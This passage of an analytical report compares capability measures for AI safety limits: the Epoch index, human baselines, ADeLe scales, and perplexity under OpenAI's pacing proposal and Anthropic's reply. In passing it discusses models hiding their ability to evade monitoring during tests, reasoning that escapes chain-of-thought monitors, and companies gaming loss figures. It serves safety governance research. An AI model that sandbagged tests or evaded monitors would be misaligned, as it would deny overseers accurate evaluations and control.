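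This reply is strong for cyber attacks, where such checks are possible, and much weaker for biology, where nobody should wait for attacks to find out whether the experts were right. Researchers can still test single stages with harmless substitutes, as the laboratory trial did with growing cells. If a company publishes its estimate for each stage, with a range, researchers can use the next trial to correct one of them. Readers may not notice that a trial contradicts one of the company's assumptions if it publishes only the conclusion that the risk is low.

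## Capability scales built without a human yardstick

Estimates of expected harm still depend on people for some inputs. Other scales use only models' results, so they keep working after models overtake every expert. But a company can base a risk threshold on such a scale only if a higher score means more danger and outsiders can check the score.

### One number from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gives each model a single number for general ability. Its method comes from researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has extended it. Each model has an ability, A, and each test has a difficulty, D. A computer looks for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once, using the formula

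expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

where s is larger for tests that separate strong and weak models more sharply. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability.

Suppose an older model scores 80% on test X and 50% on test Y, while a newer one scores 80% on Y and 50% on Z. Y is the only test both models took, and the newer model's odds of success on it are four times the older one's. If s is the same for every test, the formula implies the same ratio on X and Z. It therefore predicts that the older model would score 20% on Z, which it hasn't taken, and that the newer one would score 94% on X, which it hasn't taken either. Researchers can link years of models this way, adding harder tests when models saturate the old ones.

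The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures other models against those two. Leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year. Adding new tests or models can shift every score except those two, so a model could cross a threshold of, say, 165 without anyone retesting it. A company that wanted such a threshold would have to freeze one version of the index.

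A model with a higher score is more likely to be able to do something dangerous, because abilities tend to rise together. But two models can both score 155 even if one is much better at biology and the other at breaking into networks. The index is therefore better for detecting when general progress speeds up, which is how Anterola and colleagues use it, than for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Anyone can recalculate it from published scores, but outsiders need the company's own results for an unreleased model.

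### Adding people to the index

Few readers know what an ability of 2.54 means, so the policy lab treated groups of people as if they were models and estimated their abilities from scores in earlier studies. The estimates (the original method uses smaller numbers than Epoch's published index) were 0.55 for average people, 1.54 for skilled generalists, 2.54 for experts in the relevant field and 2.97 for committees of such experts. The experts tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the committees were slightly above GPT-5's 2.81. A few exceptional individuals reached 4.53.

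The lab got this sensible order only after it removed eight of the 38 tests. With all of them included, average people ranked above the generalists and the experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for the AI models that largely determined the difficulty ratings. Generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. On one set of graduate-level questions, people with or working towards doctorates in other fields scored 22%, less than the 25% they could expect from guessing. Most groups had only two to four scores.

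Better data could put experts back above average people, but it wouldn't fix a deeper problem with comparing people and models. In the formula, a test-taker with more ability has a higher expected score on every test. If people beat a model at abstract puzzles and the model beats the same people at specialist science, a single ability number for each can't fit both results, because the first requires people to have more ability than the model and the second requires them to have less.

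The lab's later version gives each test-taker four abilities and lets each test draw on them in different proportions. When the researchers left out some scores, this version predicted them much better than a single number did. The comparison with people dates from late August 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Ability | Tests that depend on it most | Leading models compared with people |
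|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Specialist science and mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including software work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Early reading and knowledge tests | Below people, but nobody had tested models newer than mid-2024 |

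If the trends continue, the lab expects models to reach expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and to surpass committees of experts in agentic work by mid-2027.

These results depend on assumptions as well as scores. The average test-taker had only about six scores, and without further assumptions the calculation gave different answers on different runs. The lab therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that newer models in a family usually improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six, while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group in agentic work.

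The scientific scale is the one most closely related to a known danger, because it includes tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons. On the chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But every model since 2023 has ranked above every human group on this scale, even models that could give an attacker little practical help. The lab attributes these rankings mostly to breadth of recall. As with the virology test, a company can no longer learn much from a model ranking "above expert", though the distances between models may still be useful.

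### Rating what a task demands

The ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) scales are based on what questions demand instead of on scores. A language model rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. The levels run from 0 to 5 and above. In spatial reasoning, copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. People agreed with the language model's ratings on a sample.

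A model's level on a dimension is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other dimension. For example, a model at level 4 in natural science can answer about half the questions that require undergraduate knowledge, if they demand no more than level 4 on the other dimensions. Unlike an index score, this level doesn't change when researchers add other models to the comparison.

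These scales still refer to people in places. Knowledge levels follow stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. The level for "volume" depends on how long a competent person would need, with level 5 starting at 16 hours. But these descriptions stay fixed when models pass them, and a level 6 can always be added.

They haven't yet written questions for one. At least one model has now exceeded level 5 on every dimension, so the strongest models' scores depend on how reliably they answer questions well below their limits. The published scores cover 21 language models, none from the Claude family. The questions are also text-only and don't involve using tools, so they leave out much of what a cyber attack requires.

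ADeLe could still link capabilities to danger more specifically than a general index does. Suppose a step in making a pathogen demands level 5 in natural science and level 4 in spatial reasoning (invented figures). A model at level 6 in science and level 2 in spatial reasoning would probably fail, and the company would know to watch its spatial reasoning. Someone would first have to rate real attack steps and check that models' ability profiles predict success at them. Outsiders can check a rating by applying the written definition to the question, which is easier than checking a difficulty inferred from hundreds of scores.

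### How well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures something more basic than success at tasks. Researchers give a model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token (word fragment) that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.8 equally likely options. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.04 here and falls as predictions improve.

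The score depends on how a company divides text into tokens. The model in the example gives the whole passage a probability of 1/64. If another model gives the passage the same probability but divides it into six tokens, its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, or 2, even though both models predict the text equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any shared limit. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

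The choice of text also matters, because a model that has memorised the test will seem to predict it well. OpenAI therefore uses its own private code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the company's internal codebase "a very good held out" because they know it isn't public. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to that code.

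### OpenAI publishes its curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed basing shared safety limits on them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pretraining, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly "harness" that intelligence. If this is right, perplexity tracks the source of new capabilities, and nobody has to guess in advance which ones to test.

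The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of roughly 50%, but doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

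Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's essay does not say where the first limit should be.

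Computing power is the older yardstick that doesn't involve people, but a limit on it would miss improvements from better methods. Perplexity registers a better pretrained model however the company achieved it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

Perplexity is much less informative about danger, and Pachocki acknowledges that it is detached from practical evaluations. A company can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether to guard against pathogens, cyber attacks or something nobody has thought to test. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

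The published curve also shows that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later and is far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that, on this evidence, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and had little test data.

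### Anthropic's answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The last three points on Anthropic's curve represent unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

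Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Faisal reports that Kaplan shows this by comparing OpenAI's loss figures with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Index score |
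|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points, more than a year of progress at Epoch's usual rate. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss usually sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a serious fault in a safety limit, which depends on an upper bound.

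Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

A less conspicuous trick would be enough. A company could make its model put 7% of its probability on meaningless tokens at every step. Every real token's probability would fall by 7%, which would add about 0.07 to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.69 would score 0.76. The company could restore the model's original performance by filtering out the meaningless tokens whenever it uses the model.

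The third objection is that if companies agree to limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

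OpenAI hadn't proposed using loss alone. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and the proposal also refers to "other measurements". Kaplan's figures are a strong case against using only loss, and they show that the proposal would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

### How much a limit would slow progress

Open-weight models offer a way to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one on text newer than the models' training data, correcting for differences in tokens. He then estimated how the Epoch score depended on perplexity and release date.

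Newer models gained 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, while the leading open-weight models gained 13.3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have left about 52% of the progress in place (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

The real effect could be smaller, because companies would move staff and computing power from pretraining to later training. It could be larger if later training runs into limits without better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that companies could already build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models through later training alone. Such a system could then probably build even more capable models despite the limit.

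Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company could keep discovering better pretraining methods under the limit, then apply them all at once when the limit rose or the agreement collapsed. They still support the proposal because a slower pace allows more time and companies could amend a flawed standard, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

### Who could check the score

The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. As things stand, each company would measure its models on its own private code and decide for itself whether it had reached the limit.

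Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies. Ivanov compared models from different developers on the same recent text, which shows that such a test can work. His results barely changed when he switched between code, web pages and other material. But Ivanov could download the models he tested, while an independent body would need access to the leading companies' pretrained models, which those companies don't release.

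A shared test would show whether a company had reported its score accurately, but not whether it had deliberately made the model's predictions worse. Larsen and colleagues say auditors would have to read the training code and data to find that out, and perhaps train the model further to recover hidden abilities. Even then, auditors might not be able to tell whether a new way of dividing text into tokens was a trick or an honest improvement.

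Kaplan wants outside auditors working inside the companies to check three measures alongside loss: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each is more closely tied to a specific danger than perplexity is, but harder to measure.

### A limit relative to people, on a scale without people

Altman and Brockman propose limits "relative to people" in OpenAI's November 30 essay, but Constantin reports that they recommend perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". An IQ of 100 is defined as the average person's score, but no perplexity value is defined that way. A loss of 0.76 therefore doesn't show whether a model is ahead of people or by how much.

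Researchers could score people on predicting tokens, but the score would mostly measure skill at an unfamiliar guessing game. They could also convert a model's loss into an index score and compare that with the human groups' scores. But models with the same loss can be 22 points apart on the index, and how they compare with people depends on the ability being measured.

The human baseline also changes. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports Altman saying that the limits can rise as "human capabilities grow". If that includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model raises the human baseline and therefore the limit on the next model. The same problem arises when a control group uses last year's model. Comparing AI with people who work without it would avoid this, but the people who supervise the systems will have AI tools.

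Tying the limit to monitoring avoids much of this difficulty, because a company needs to know only whether people, with the best tools they have, can still detect what the model is doing, not how the model compares with people in general. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on this as well. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding" might be beyond human control.

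Perplexity may be more useful for judging how well a model can be monitored than for measuring its intelligence. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning sees less of it. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls.

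Suppose monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts by a model with a loss of 0.76, but only 70% at 0.70 (invented figures). If the required rate is 90% and the catch rate falls steadily between those points, the limit should be about 0.75. If better monitors catch 92% at 0.70, companies can safely move the limit there. The limit is expressed in perplexity but set by the catch rate, which companies would have to measure again whenever they changed how they train models after pretraining.

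Pachocki's example of a milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, but it doesn't specify how well the successor has to work. Kaplan's proposed tests of whether models can evade monitoring could supply a catch rate, as long as the models don't hide that ability during the tests.
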